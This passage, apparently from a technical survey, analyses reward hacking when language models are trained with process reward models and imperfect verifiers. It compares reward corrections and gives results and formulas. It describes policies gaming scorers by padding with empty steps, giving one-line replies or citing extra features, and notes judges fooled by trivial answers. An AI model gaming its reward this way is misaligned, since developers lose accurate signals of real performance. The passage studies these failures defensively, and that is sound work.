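Forbes and colleagues appear to have made the only direct comparison that counts both false positives and false negatives. They calculated returns for about 84,000 stored responses under the raw step scores, Delta, GRM and ADOPS, and checked which responses had the highest return for their prompt. The raw scores and Delta produced both kinds of error. GRM and ADOPS produced neither, but this follows from their formulas. Delta's false positives are also harder to interpret than they look.

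### The VersaPRM dataset

The responses come from a dataset that Zeng, Zhang and colleagues built for *VersaPRM*. They took 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subject categories, including mathematics, law and history. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question. Zeng and colleagues removed solutions that were longer than 2,048 tokens or had no readable answer, which left 84,098, or about 15 per question.

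Zeng and colleagues then gave a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, each solution along with the correct answer and had it look for the first bad step. They labeled every step before the bad one +1, labeled the bad step −1, and discarded the steps after it. If the model found no bad step, they labeled every step +1.

A stored response therefore has at most one −1, always on its last step. Response B from the earlier example, which opens with a mistake and then repairs it, would be stored as a single bad step. Of the 84,098 responses, 47,163 have a bad step and 36,935 have none.

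The labelling model only had to report the first bad step, so "OK" steps that add little, such as "Good job!", also received the full score of +1.

Zeng and colleagues checked 90 responses by hand. They agreed with the labelling model on 83 per cent of the responses it had passed and 70 per cent of those it had flagged. They estimated that about 75 per cent of the dataset has correct labels. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also warns that labels from a language model can be noisy.

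### The results

Forbes and colleagues calculated each response's return by summing its step labels and adding 1 point if the final answer was correct. They then compared it with the highest return for the same prompt. A correct response with a return below the highest is a false negative, and a wrong response that matched the highest is a false positive. They used the dataset's step labels rather than scores from a trained PRM.

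The first four columns of figures show the results as percentages of all responses. The last two convert these into percentages of the correct and the wrong responses.

| Reward | True positive | True negative | False positive | False negative | Correct responses ranked highest | Wrong responses ranked highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 7.4 | 44.6 | 3.2 | 44.8 | 14 | 7 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 34.2 | 13.5 | 0.6 | 99 | 28 |
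| GRM | 52.2 | 47.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 0 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 47.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 | 0 |

With raw scores, only 14 per cent of correct responses get the highest return for their prompt. Delta gives the highest return to about 99 per cent of correct responses, but also to 28 per cent of wrong ones, four times the rate for raw scores.

### Why raw scores rank so many correct responses too low

Differences in length probably explain most of the false negatives under raw scores. A correct response with $n$ good steps and no bad ones has a return of $n+1$. Two such responses with five and six steps therefore have returns of 6 and 7, and the shorter one counts as a false negative.

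Many of these errors would do little harm in training. Suppose a group has three correct responses that return 5, 6 and 7 and a wrong one that returns 1. The two shorter correct responses, which return 5 and 6, are false negatives, but all three correct responses are above the group's mean of 4.75, so GRPO still makes them more likely. The damaging errors occur when a wrong response has the highest return, and Forbes and colleagues do not report how many of the false negatives come from prompts where this happens.

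To match a correct response with $n$ good steps, a wrong response needs $n+2$ good steps before its first bad one. This fits the incentive that Forbes and colleagues describe, to write long, plausible reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, but they give no figures for the length of the false positives.

Such cases could be more common in training than in Zeng and colleagues' data, because their stored responses omit every step after the first error. During training, a PRM scores every step, so a wrong response can make its mistake early and still gain reward from later steps. The 2,048-token limit also removed the longest responses, where padding would have increased the reward most.

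### Where Delta's false positives come from

Delta's step rewards cancel until only the first step's score remains, as Gao and colleagues show. That leaves very few possible returns when every label is +1 or −1:

| Final answer | First step good | First step bad | First step bad, score ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The last column is needed because, if the first step is bad, it is also the last one the dataset stores, and Delta as Gao and colleagues define it ignores the last step's score. Forbes and colleagues do not say how they handled this case.

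Delta produces few false negatives because a bad step after the first does not affect the return. About 52 per cent of responses have a correct answer but only 44 per cent have no bad step, so if the results cover the whole dataset, at least 8 per cent are correct despite a bad step. Yet only 0.6 per cent of responses are false negatives under Delta.

The false positives are harder to explain. Leaving aside one-step responses, a wrong response can rank highest only if the prompt has no correct responses or all of them start with a bad step.

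Correct responses that start badly can't explain all the false positives if Delta counts the bad first step. In that case, any such prompt with a false positive must also have a false negative, because its correct responses return 0 and the wrong one returns 1. A prompt has at most 16 responses, so there can be at most 15 false positives for each false negative. False negatives are 0.6 per cent of responses, so this can explain false positives of up to 9 per cent, or just under 10 per cent allowing for rounding, but the reported figure is 13.5 per cent.

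If Delta ignores the bad first step, this limit no longer applies, because the correct response ties with the wrong one at 1 and isn't a false negative. But then about one prompt in eight would need to have correct responses that all start badly, which seems unlikely. On prompts where another correct response starts well, correct responses that start badly are false negatives, and these make up only 0.6 per cent of the dataset.

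Prompts with no correct response are a more likely source. On such a prompt, every wrong response with a good first step ties for the highest return. If nearly all responses start well, about 780 such prompts, or 14 per cent of the total, would produce the reported figure. A model that gets about half of its answers right could easily fail that many prompts on every attempt.

### Prompts with no correct response

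This explanation conflicts with the zeros for GRM and ADOPS, at least if Forbes and colleagues treated every method alike. GRM gives each wrong response a return of 0. If all the responses to a prompt are wrong, they tie for the highest return, and a literal count would make every one a false positive.

The wording of the abstract suggests a way to avoid this problem that could work for GRM but not for ADOPS. Forbes and colleagues write that they measured each response against the "highest positive-return trajectory", and a return of 0 is not positive. In ADOPS, when no response is correct, the best correct total in the formula is presumably 0, the lowest value the formula allows. A wrong response whose step labels add up to at least 1 then returns $1-\varepsilon$, which is positive, so the highest of these responses would be a false positive.

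Leaving out prompts with no correct response would explain both zeros, but it would bring back the problem with Delta. The whole table would fit if Forbes and colleagues instead compared responses to those prompts with a return of 1, the return a correct answer earns without any credit for its steps. The GRM returns of 0 and the ADOPS returns of at most $1-\varepsilon$ are below 1, while Delta's wrong responses with good first steps have a return of exactly 1. The abstract doesn't describe such a rule, and the published figures aren't enough to tell whether they used it, though the code or a count of errors for each prompt probably would be.

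How badly Delta does in this comparison depends on how many of its false positives come from prompts where every sampled response is wrong. On those prompts, a wrong response with the highest return does not show that Delta changed the best policy, because if the policy later found a correct response with a good first step, that response would return 2 and rank first. If most of Delta's false positives come from these prompts, the clearest evidence that Delta changes the best policy is its 0.6 per cent of false negatives. Most of those probably rank below another correct response, so they do not reduce accuracy.

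Part of the 3.2 per cent for the raw scores may also come from prompts with no correct response, because some response must rank highest even when all are wrong.

### Ties inflate Delta's count

Delta also has more false positives than the raw scores because it creates many more ties. About 9.5 responses per prompt have the highest return under Delta, compared with about 1.6 under raw scores. If all the responses to a prompt are wrong, raw scores might produce one false positive and Delta fourteen, even though both rewards failed on the same prompt.

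Of the responses with the highest return, 70 per cent are correct under raw scores and 79 per cent under Delta. Delta does better by this measure, even though its share of false positives is four times as large.

A PRM that outputs probabilities would break most of these ties. If two correct responses have first steps that score 0.97 and 0.96, Delta ranks the second response below the first and makes it a false negative. False negatives under Delta could then become nearly as common as under raw scores, while false positives would fall to roughly one per affected prompt. Delta's results in the table therefore depend heavily on the +1 and −1 labels.

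The counts also depend on the reward weights. Forbes and colleagues gave a correct answer 1 point, the same as a single good step. With the larger outcome reward that Gao and colleagues used in training, Delta could not have produced any false positives on prompts with a correct response.

### Why GRM and ADOPS score zero

GRM's corrected step scores always cancel out, so every correct response has a return of 1 and every wrong one has a return of 0, whatever the labels are. GRM would still have made no errors if Forbes and colleagues had replaced each label with a coin toss.

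An outcome reward with no step scores would produce the same results as GRM, so the comparison cannot show that GRM benefits from the step labels.

ADOPS has a similar built-in advantage. It raises every correct response to the best correct total and keeps every wrong response at least $\varepsilon$ below that total. If Forbes and colleagues took the best total from the responses they were classifying, as their description suggests, ADOPS could not have made an error on any prompt with a correct response. A harder test would estimate the best total from half the responses and classify the other half. Some correct responses in the second half would probably exceed the estimate, which would make other correct responses false negatives.

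GRM and ADOPS also get identical results, although they treat wrong responses very differently. Under GRM, every wrong response's return is exactly 1 below that of the correct ones, while under ADOPS the gap can be as small as $\varepsilon$. The four-way count records a true negative in either case, so it does not detect when the gap is too small. In the four-response example, ADOPS placed the wrong response C so close to A and B that GRPO would reinforce all three about equally.

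Forbes and colleagues did not test Clip, or PURE's rule of taking the lowest step score. Because no response in this dataset has more than one bad step, both methods would rank responses in the same order: correct with no bad step, wrong with no bad step, correct with a bad step, and wrong with a bad step. A correct response with a bad step would be a false negative if another response to the same prompt had no bad step. Correct responses with a bad step make up at least 8 per cent of the dataset, so both methods would probably have many more false negatives than Delta.

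### Ranking stored responses is not training

Forbes and colleagues show that, on one set of stored responses, GRM and ADOPS remove the incentive to prefer a wrong response over a correct one. This is narrower than their claim to have demonstrated in practice that the two methods prevent reward hacking. They report no training runs, so their results don't measure accuracy or how fast a policy would learn.

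All the responses came from a single model before any reinforcement learning on these rewards. The exploits described earlier, such as long runs of empty steps or a reply that just says "Thank you.", emerged during training, so a dataset collected beforehand is unlikely to contain many of them. GRM and ADOPS would still rank such replies below a correct response, but the error rates of raw scores and Delta could change a great deal as the policy changes.

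The existing training results don't match the false-positive figures. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy collapsed with raw step scores but not with Delta, yet in Forbes and colleagues' comparison, Delta has four times as many false positives as the raw scores. The tasks, weights and step scores all differ, but a likely reason is that raw scores let a policy raise its return indefinitely by adding steps, whereas Delta does not. The false-positive figures are based on which stored responses rank highest, so they don't measure how much a policy could gain by writing new ones.

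A count of zero errors also does not imply useful learning. In the original GRM's grid-world test, subtracting the whole bonus at the last step preserved the best policies, but the agent learned almost nothing. Zeng and colleagues leave using VersaPRM as a reward for reinforcement learning to future work, and the comparison does not settle that question.

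## Repairing the step scorer itself

The corrections so far change how the PRM's scores enter the reward without changing the PRM itself. Some researchers have instead tried to make the scores more accurate. But accuracy does not guarantee a safe reward and is not always necessary for one.

### Step errors and response errors

The table gives returns for the four example responses, first with every step label right and then with every label reversed.

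| Response | Final answer | Raw sum, labels right | Raw sum, labels reversed | GRM, labels right | GRM, labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | correct | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | wrong | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | wrong | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With raw sums, a wrong response has the highest return in both cases, and perfect labels only change which one, from D to C. Perfect labels would also reward padding. A step that restates the problem is true, so a perfect judge of correctness would give it +1 every time the policy wrote it.

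GRM cancels the step scores within each response, so even reversed labels cannot change which response is best. They can still give credit to the wrong steps if the algorithm credits steps separately. The PRM's accuracy matters much more in training without an outcome reward, because the policy then has no other signal of which answers are right.

### Where wrong labels come from

In the labels for Gao and colleagues' PRM, a step counted as correct if at least one of eight sampled continuations reached the right answer. If a single continuation succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of a "correct" label is

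$$1-(1-q)^8$$

A step is labelled "correct" if at least one of eight continuations from it succeeds. If the step contains a mistake that the model writing the continuations corrects one time in ten, it is still labelled "correct" 57 per cent of the time. If the model corrects the mistake one time in five, the figure is 83 per cent. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If only one continuation in twenty succeeds after a sound step, all eight fail 66 per cent of the time, and the step is labelled "bad".

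The label therefore depends on both the step and the model that writes the continuations. Using a stronger model or sampling more continuations causes fewer good steps to be labeled bad, but more bad steps to be labeled good.

Labels from people and judge models have other problems. It is often unclear what counts as a correct step once the reasoning contains an error, so Gadetsky and colleagues train their PRMs to find only the first bad step. Judge models also make plain mistakes, and they mislabelled about a quarter of the VersaPRM dataset.

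The source of a PRM's labels seems to matter little when the PRM is used to choose among finished solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten PRMs each pick the best of eight solutions on three mathematics benchmarks. Some had learned from human labels, some from sampled continuations or final answers, and one without labels. Their average accuracy ranged only from 60.0 to 60.8 per cent, although at least one of the eight solutions was right 69.1 per cent of the time. Two of these PRMs differed much more clearly when used in training.

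### Adjusting for style

One PRM scored a step 0.973 even though the step required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song et al., 2026) attributes such scores to biased labels. Annotators may favour certain phrases, templates or step lengths, and a PRM trained on their labels learns to reward these features.

Let $X$ be the reasoning, $Y$ its correctness label, and $Z$ a feature that has nothing to do with correctness, equal to 1 if present and 0 if not. The PRM learns to predict

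$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]=\sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,Z=z]\,P(Z=z\mid X)$$

If annotators approve nearly every step that has the feature and almost none that lack it, this is close to $P(Z=1\mid X)$. The PRM has then learned to detect the feature. The remedy is a standard tool of causal inference called backdoor adjustment. It weights the two cases by how common the feature is in general:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(X)]=\sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y\mid X,Z=z]\,P(Z=z)$$

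For example, suppose the PRM scores a step 0.9 with the feature and 0.3 without it, and half of all steps have the feature. The adjusted score is 0.6 whether or not the step has the feature, so adding it does not raise the score.

To apply this, Song and colleagues had to find the feature inside the PRM and vary it. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. They trained one for each layer of the PRM on 18,000 solutions containing over 190,000 steps. They labelled steps by hand to separate those that were wrong but scored highly from the rest, and kept the features whose average activation differed most between the two groups. To score a new step, they set these features to a range of typical values, run the PRM for each, and average the scores, weighted by how often each value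 occurs.

They tested the adjusted scores in beam search, which extends several partial solutions step by step and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of three policies, two PRMs and two benchmarks, by 0.3 to 3.6 points. The average gain was 2.9 points on MATH and 1.6 on GSM8K. Varying randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores.

However, the adjustment lowered the scores of wrong but highly rated steps by only about 0.04 on average. A drop of that size would leave the contradictory step above 0.9. Beam search can still benefit, because a small change can reorder candidates with similar scores.

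The method for choosing features may also select some that have nothing to do with style. The steps in the first group are both wrong and highly scored, so a feature that tracks either property could pass the test. Averaging over a feature that signals a real mistake would remove useful information. The accuracy gains suggest that this did not happen often, but they do not show that the chosen features are the stylistic ones the theory describes.

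Song and colleagues use "reward hacking" for any case where a PRM scores a wrong step above a right one. Their policy never trains on the scores, so it cannot learn to exploit them. Tiwari and colleagues' rephrasing tests suggest that training can expose weaknesses that ordinary text does not, so a list of features made before training could miss some that a policy later learns to exploit.

### Tying each step to the final answer

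Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, change what the scorer predicts. Their method, conditional reward modeling (CRM), treats a solution as a series of chances to go irreparably wrong. At each step $t$, the model predicts $h_t$, the probability that this step puts the correct answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability of getting through $t$ steps without such an error is

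$$S_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}(1-h_k)$$

and the reward for each step is

$$r_t=\log(1-h_t),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t=\log S_T$$

After the last step, $S_T$ is the predicted probability that the answer is correct. The total reward therefore has a clear meaning, unlike a sum of separate PRM scores.

Suppose the model gives each sound step in the example a 5 per cent chance of being fatal, and C's last step a 90 per cent chance. A then totals −0.15 and C totals −2.61. C's six good steps cannot raise its total, because no step can score above zero. This limit, which Clip also imposes, removes the incentive to pad.

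However, small error probabilities add up over many steps. If the scorer gives each step a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a correct response with five steps has a total of −0.10 and one with fifty steps has a total of −1.01, so the longer one is a false negative.

The training objective has one part for correct responses and another for wrong ones. If $z$ is the labelled position of the first fatal step, the model minimises

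$$-\log S_T\quad\text{if the answer is correct}$$

$$-\log(1-S_T)-\log\Big(h_z\prod_{k<z}(1-h_k)\Big)\quad\text{if the answer is wrong}$$

The first line pushes every $h_t$ in a correct response towards zero, including the one for B's opening mistake. This is a questionable judgement of that step, and the same happens to bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. But it helps rank responses, since A and B should tie.

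Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from potential-based shaping, with $\log S_t$ as the potential, and cite its guarantee that the best policies are preserved. But that guarantee requires the potential to end at zero, and here it ends at $\log S_T$, the log of the scorer's predicted probability that the finished response is correct. Without an outcome reward, the policy is trained only to maximize this prediction. Even when an outcome reward is added, prediction errors can rank a wrong response above a correct one. At equal weights, a correct response that the scorer gives a 30 per cent chance of being correct receives $1+\log 0.3$, or −0.20, while a wrong one that it gives a 90 per cent chance receives $\log 0.9$, or −0.11. Unlike GRM, CRM therefore relies on accurate predictions to preserve the best policies.

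The training results are still good. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards. The table averages their results over three larger benchmarks (MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench) and three small competition sets totalling 100 problems.

| Reward used in training | Larger benchmarks (per cent) | Small competition sets (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 50.9 | 36.4 |
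| Ordinary PRM | 46.8 | 26.9 |
| PURE, step scores only | 47.8 | 36.6 |
| CRM | 52.4 | 44.7 |
| PURE + outcome reward | 54.6 | 38.9 |
| CRM + outcome reward | 55.2 | 44.1 |

CRM without an outcome reward did slightly better than the outcome reward alone on the larger benchmarks. Its lead on the small sets amounts to only eight problems. Combining the two rewards gained about 4 points over the outcome reward alone on the larger benchmarks, which is stronger evidence that the step scores help. Zhang and colleagues report one figure per setting, so the variation between runs is unknown.

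When the policy was trained with the ordinary PRM, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell, and the policy wrote long, highly repetitive responses. Neither problem occurred with CRM. Zhang and colleagues attribute this difference to the link between the steps and the outcome. But CRM's step rewards are never positive, so repetition cannot raise their total, which may explain part of the difference. Training with an ordinary PRM whose scores had been converted to logarithms would help separate the two explanations.

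Another of their experiments shows how much CRM depends on step labels. They trained versions of the scorer with different shares of the first-error labels, then used each one to choose among solutions to MATH500 problems. With all the labels, accuracy rose from 53.0 to 56.6 per cent as the number of candidates grew from 8 to 128. With none, it fell from 47.0 to 38.2 per cent, because a larger pool gives a flawed scorer more chances to overrate a wrong solution. At 128 candidates, using a tenth of the labels recovered about half of the accuracy lost by using none, so CRM can work with fewer step labels but still needs some.

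### Training a scorer without labels

In place of labels, Gadetsky and colleagues use the "+" and "−" probabilities of a language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To test whether the first error is at step $j$, they mark the earlier steps "+" and step $j$ "−", and calculate

$$\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the model's probabilities for the two marks after step $t$. A high value means that the model finds this position plausible.

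Gadetsky and colleagues scored about 13 solutions together, so that the marks on earlier solutions served as examples for later ones. They then trained a PRM to choose error positions that raised the joint score. This created a small reward-hacking problem, because the joint score was also high when every solution had the same mark, such as "no error". They added a penalty that applies when more than about three-quarters of the predictions fall into these patterns.

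They measured step errors directly on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which the first mistake is marked. The table compares their PRM with the same language model judging one solution at a time.

| Source of problems | Finds the first error, single judge (per cent) | Finds the first error, trained PRM | Recognises a correct solution, single judge | Recognises a correct solution, trained PRM |
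|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37 | 44 | 75 | 89 |
| MATH | 33 | 41 | 61 | 72 |
| OlympiadBench | 22 | 35 | 46 | 55 |
| Omni-MATH | 19 | 34 | 44 | 48 |

The PRM is better than the judge everywhere but still misses or misplaces most first errors. On the hardest problems, it also flags more than half of the correct solutions.

In Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, this unreliable scorer held up better in reinforcement learning than a PRM that had the same architecture and learned from the same solutions, but with human labels. The two were almost equally good at judging finished solutions, with average accuracies of 60.1 and 60.0 per cent in the best-of-eight test. Each was also used to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with PURE's minimum rule and no outcome reward. Training collapsed within 50 updates with the human-labelled PRM, but with the unsupervised PRM it ran to the end, after 532 updates,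 with no sign of reward hacking. The resulting policy was slightly more accurate than one trained on outcome rewards.

Qwen2.5-7B exploited both PRMs, but in different ways. With the human-labelled PRM, it collapsed at around update 30 and wrote empty or nearly empty replies. With the unsupervised PRM, it lasted until around update 100, then began to stop after one sensible step. For example, when asked to solve $|2n-7|=3$, it correctly split the equation into two cases and ended its response there.

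The unsupervised PRM may have avoided overfitting to quirks of the human labels, or it may have benefited from being trained by reinforcement learning instead of learning to imitate labels. Gadetsky and colleagues write that they have not fully established the cause. Their comparison shows that two PRMs can be equally good at choosing solutions but differ greatly in how quickly a policy learns to exploit them.

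### Which errors training exploits

The effect of a scorer's errors is hard to measure in mathematics because nobody has exact scores for every line of reasoning. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where exact scores exist. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any previous violations. A language model explains each decision by citing the features responsible. There are 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can check them all and list every smallest set of features that settles a decision.

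Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one such set, and recall is the largest share of any one set that the explanation covers. The exact reward is the harmonic mean of the two, minus penalties for excess length or a wrong decision. It is an exact judgement of the reasons given, but it scores each explanation as a whole rather than step by step.

Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded the scorer in seven ways. Before training, they measured each version's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different true rewards, counting a tie as half an error. They also recorded whether its scores were too high on average (*optimistic*) or too low (*pessimistic*).

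They trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with each scorer and measured the exact reward throughout. The model started at 0.731. Two runs trained on the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905, an average of 0.871. Where the table gives two results, they come from two random seeds.

| Scorer used in training | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
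| Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures only recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 0.05 | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 0.15 | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 0.30 | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Cannot distinguish some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
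| Uses a language model to read the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The value for the language model judge comes from a separate audit on the training rules.

The second scorer, which Arunkumar and colleagues call the sufficiency proxy, produced the clearest reward hacking. In the first run, its final reward was 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 because the policy had learned to cite more features. Suppose three features settle a decision and an explanation cites eight, including those three. The proxy gives the explanation the full score. If only those three matter, the exact reward is about 0.55, because precision is 3/8. The recall-only scorer also fails to penalize extra features, and the policy exploited it in the same way.

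Errors in the level of the scores were much less harmful. When one rule was missing, the scorer's rewards were more than 0.3 too low, yet the policy finished in the same range as those trained on the exact reward. GRPO-style training is unaffected by an error that lowers all the scores in a group equally. These runs can't rule out small harms, though, because the two exact-reward runs themselves differ by 0.067. One run with the scorer that confuses related features ended 0.065 below their average, outside the 0.05 margin that Arunkumar and colleagues had set for a harmless error.

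Random misreadings gave the policy nothing to exploit, but they still did considerable damage because they made the reward noisier and the policy learned less. The scorer that checked only the decision failed because almost every explanation got the decision right. All responses in a group then received the same score, and 137 of the 150 training steps gave no signal. This result is little evidence against outcome rewards in mathematics, where the developer cares about the final answer, because the aim here was to improve the reasons.

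The harm a scorer does depends on both its selection error and how often its scores produce an update, since a tied group produces none. Arunkumar and colleagues multiplied selection error by the share of training steps that had any signal, and found that the loss of true reward was roughly proportional to this product. For the same product, the loss was about 2.3 times as large for optimistic scorers as for pessimistic ones. They suggest this is because an optimistic scorer steers the policy toward a bad behaviour, while a pessimistic one mainly withholds reward from good behaviour.

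They repeated the experiment in different software with two models and several settings. The sufficiency proxy lowered the true reward in all ten runs, and in seven of them by more than two standard errors. But the losses were smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the gap. Phi-3.5-mini lost almost nothing when it started at 0.672, but lost 0.087 when extra preparation raised its starting score to 0.764, so a policy may need some competence at the task before it can exploit the scorer.

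The study covers one narrow task and models of about 4 billion parameters, and several scorers had only one run in the original experiment. It also did not add step scores to an outcome reward, so its figures do not apply to the corrections in earlier sections.

Selection error is still a useful measure for PRMs if developers calculate it for the whole return. In the four-response example, the raw sum of perfect step labels ranks C above both A and B. This misranks two of the four pairs of correct and wrong responses, so the selection error is 0.5, the same as chance, compared with zero under GRM.

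The choice of test responses matters too. Arunkumar and colleagues caught the sufficiency proxy before training began because they deliberately included explanations with too many citations in their audit. An equivalent test for a PRM would include solutions padded with steps such as "Step done.", replies that stop after one harmless sentence, and samples from a policy already trained against that PRM.

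## When the final-answer check is wrong

GRM and ADOPS preserve the best policy under the outcome reward, so they also preserve that reward's mistakes. The verifier that produces the reward can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. If these mistakes are random, training is usually slower but still improves the policy. But if the policy can learn to trigger them, accuracy can fall almost to zero while the reward approaches its maximum.

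### Two verifier error rates

The verifier's *false-positive rate*, $\rho_0$, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Its *false-negative rate*, $\rho_1$, is the share of right answers that it rejects:

$$\rho_0=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong}),\qquad \rho_1=P(\text{reject}\mid\text{right})$$

The false positives and false negatives in earlier sections are errors in how a corrected reward ranks whole responses. If a developer uses the verifier to count these errors, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts looks like a true positive.

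The table shows how one verifier error changes the returns of the four example responses.

| Response | Final answer | GRM, verifier accepts C | ADOPS, verifier accepts C | GRM, verifier rejects A | ADOPS, verifier rejects A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 1 | 6 | 0 | $2-\varepsilon$ |
| B | correct | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| C | wrong | 1 | 6 | 0 | $2-\varepsilon$ |
| D | wrong | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

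If the verifier accepts C, both methods make it tie for best. ADOPS also treats C's step total of 5 as the best correct total and raises A and B to match it.

When the verifier rejects A, ADOPS with a very small $\varepsilon$ gives A a GRPO advantage of +0.58, compared with −0.58 under GRM. But C also gets +0.58, because ADOPS cannot distinguish a rejected right answer from a wrong one with good steps.

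### How often verifiers are wrong

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, concludes that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends on what it checks and who built it. Programs that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting right answers, for example because they do not recognise 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5 per cent were correct. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

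Language models used as verifiers accept wrong answers more often than rule-based checkers do. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, one such verifier had a false-positive rate of 33.6 per cent and a false-negative rate of 16.2 per cent, compared with 0 and 10.4 per cent for a rule-based checker. Some language model judges approve a response that contains only a colon.

Software tests can also miss errors. For 28.5 per cent of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

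### When random errors reverse learning

Suppose every right answer has the same chance of rejection and every wrong answer has the same chance of acceptance. A right answer then earns an average reward of $1-\rho_1$ and a wrong one earns $\rho_0$. The difference is

$$Y=1-\rho_0-\rho_1$$

This is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's index.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show how it determines the direction of learning under GRPO. Let $p$ be the share of responses to a prompt that are wrong. The verifier accepts a share $q=(1-\rho_1)(1-p)+\rho_0\,p$ of all responses, so the rewards have standard deviation $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. On average, a right answer's GRPO advantage therefore exceeds a wrong one's by

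$$\frac{Y}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

In their simplified model of training, the share of wrong responses changes over time as

$$\frac{dp}{dt}\ \propto\ -\frac{Y}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every other factor is positive, so the outcome depends on the sign of $Y$. Wrong responses disappear if $Y$ is positive and come to dominate if it is negative. If $Y$ is zero, the policy drifts without improving.

This threshold is lenient. Suppose 5 per cent of the responses to a hard prompt are right, with $\rho_0=0.1$ and $\rho_1=0.2$. Out of every hundred responses, the verifier accepts an average of 4 right ones and 9.5 wrong ones, so 70 per cent of the accepted responses are wrong. Training still improves the policy, because each right response has an 80 per cent chance of reward and each wrong one only 10 per cent.

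Rad and colleagues tested the threshold by training Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code while randomly flipping rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $Y$ was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi report that at $Y=0.3$, accuracy reached 16.0 per cent when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 per cent when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 per cent with clean rewards.

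False positives may have done more harm because they make the rewards on a hard prompt much noisier. Under the formula, on a prompt where 85 per cent of responses are wrong, the gap in advantage is 1.45 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.69 if all are false positives.

The model predicts that noisy and clean training eventually reach the same accuracy, but it assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from the reference model. Real policies also vary in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions, close to its 75.9 per cent without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30 per cent of questions, although $Y$ was still 0.4.

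### The backward correction

If a developer knows both error rates, a simple formula removes their average effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call it the *backward correction*. With observed reward $\tilde r$, which is 1 or 0, the corrected reward is

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}$$

To prove that it is unbiased, take right and wrong answers separately. The average observed reward is $1-\rho_1$ for a right answer and $\rho_0$ for a wrong one, so

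$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid\text{right}]=\frac{1-\rho_1-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid\text{wrong}]=\frac{\rho_0-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}=0$$

With $\rho_0=0.1$ and $\rho_1=0.2$, an accepted response gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. The average reward is $0.8\times1.29-0.2\times0.14=1$ for a right answer and $0.1\times1.29-0.9\times0.14=0$ for a wrong one.

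The correction is accurate only on average. It does not identify which verdicts were wrong, so a wrong answer that the verifier accepts still receives a reward of 1.29. It also amplifies noise more as the error rates rise. With both rates at 0.4, an accepted response would receive 3 and a rejected one −2.

Standard GRPO cancels the correction because the formula only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO's normalisation removes both changes. For a group with one accepted and three rejected responses, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 with or without the correction.

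Cai and colleagues recognise this problem and do not divide by the group's standard deviation. They subtract the average corrected reward of the other responses in the group, then divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. But subtracting that average still removes $\rho_0$. If $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average observed reward of the other responses, response $i$ gets

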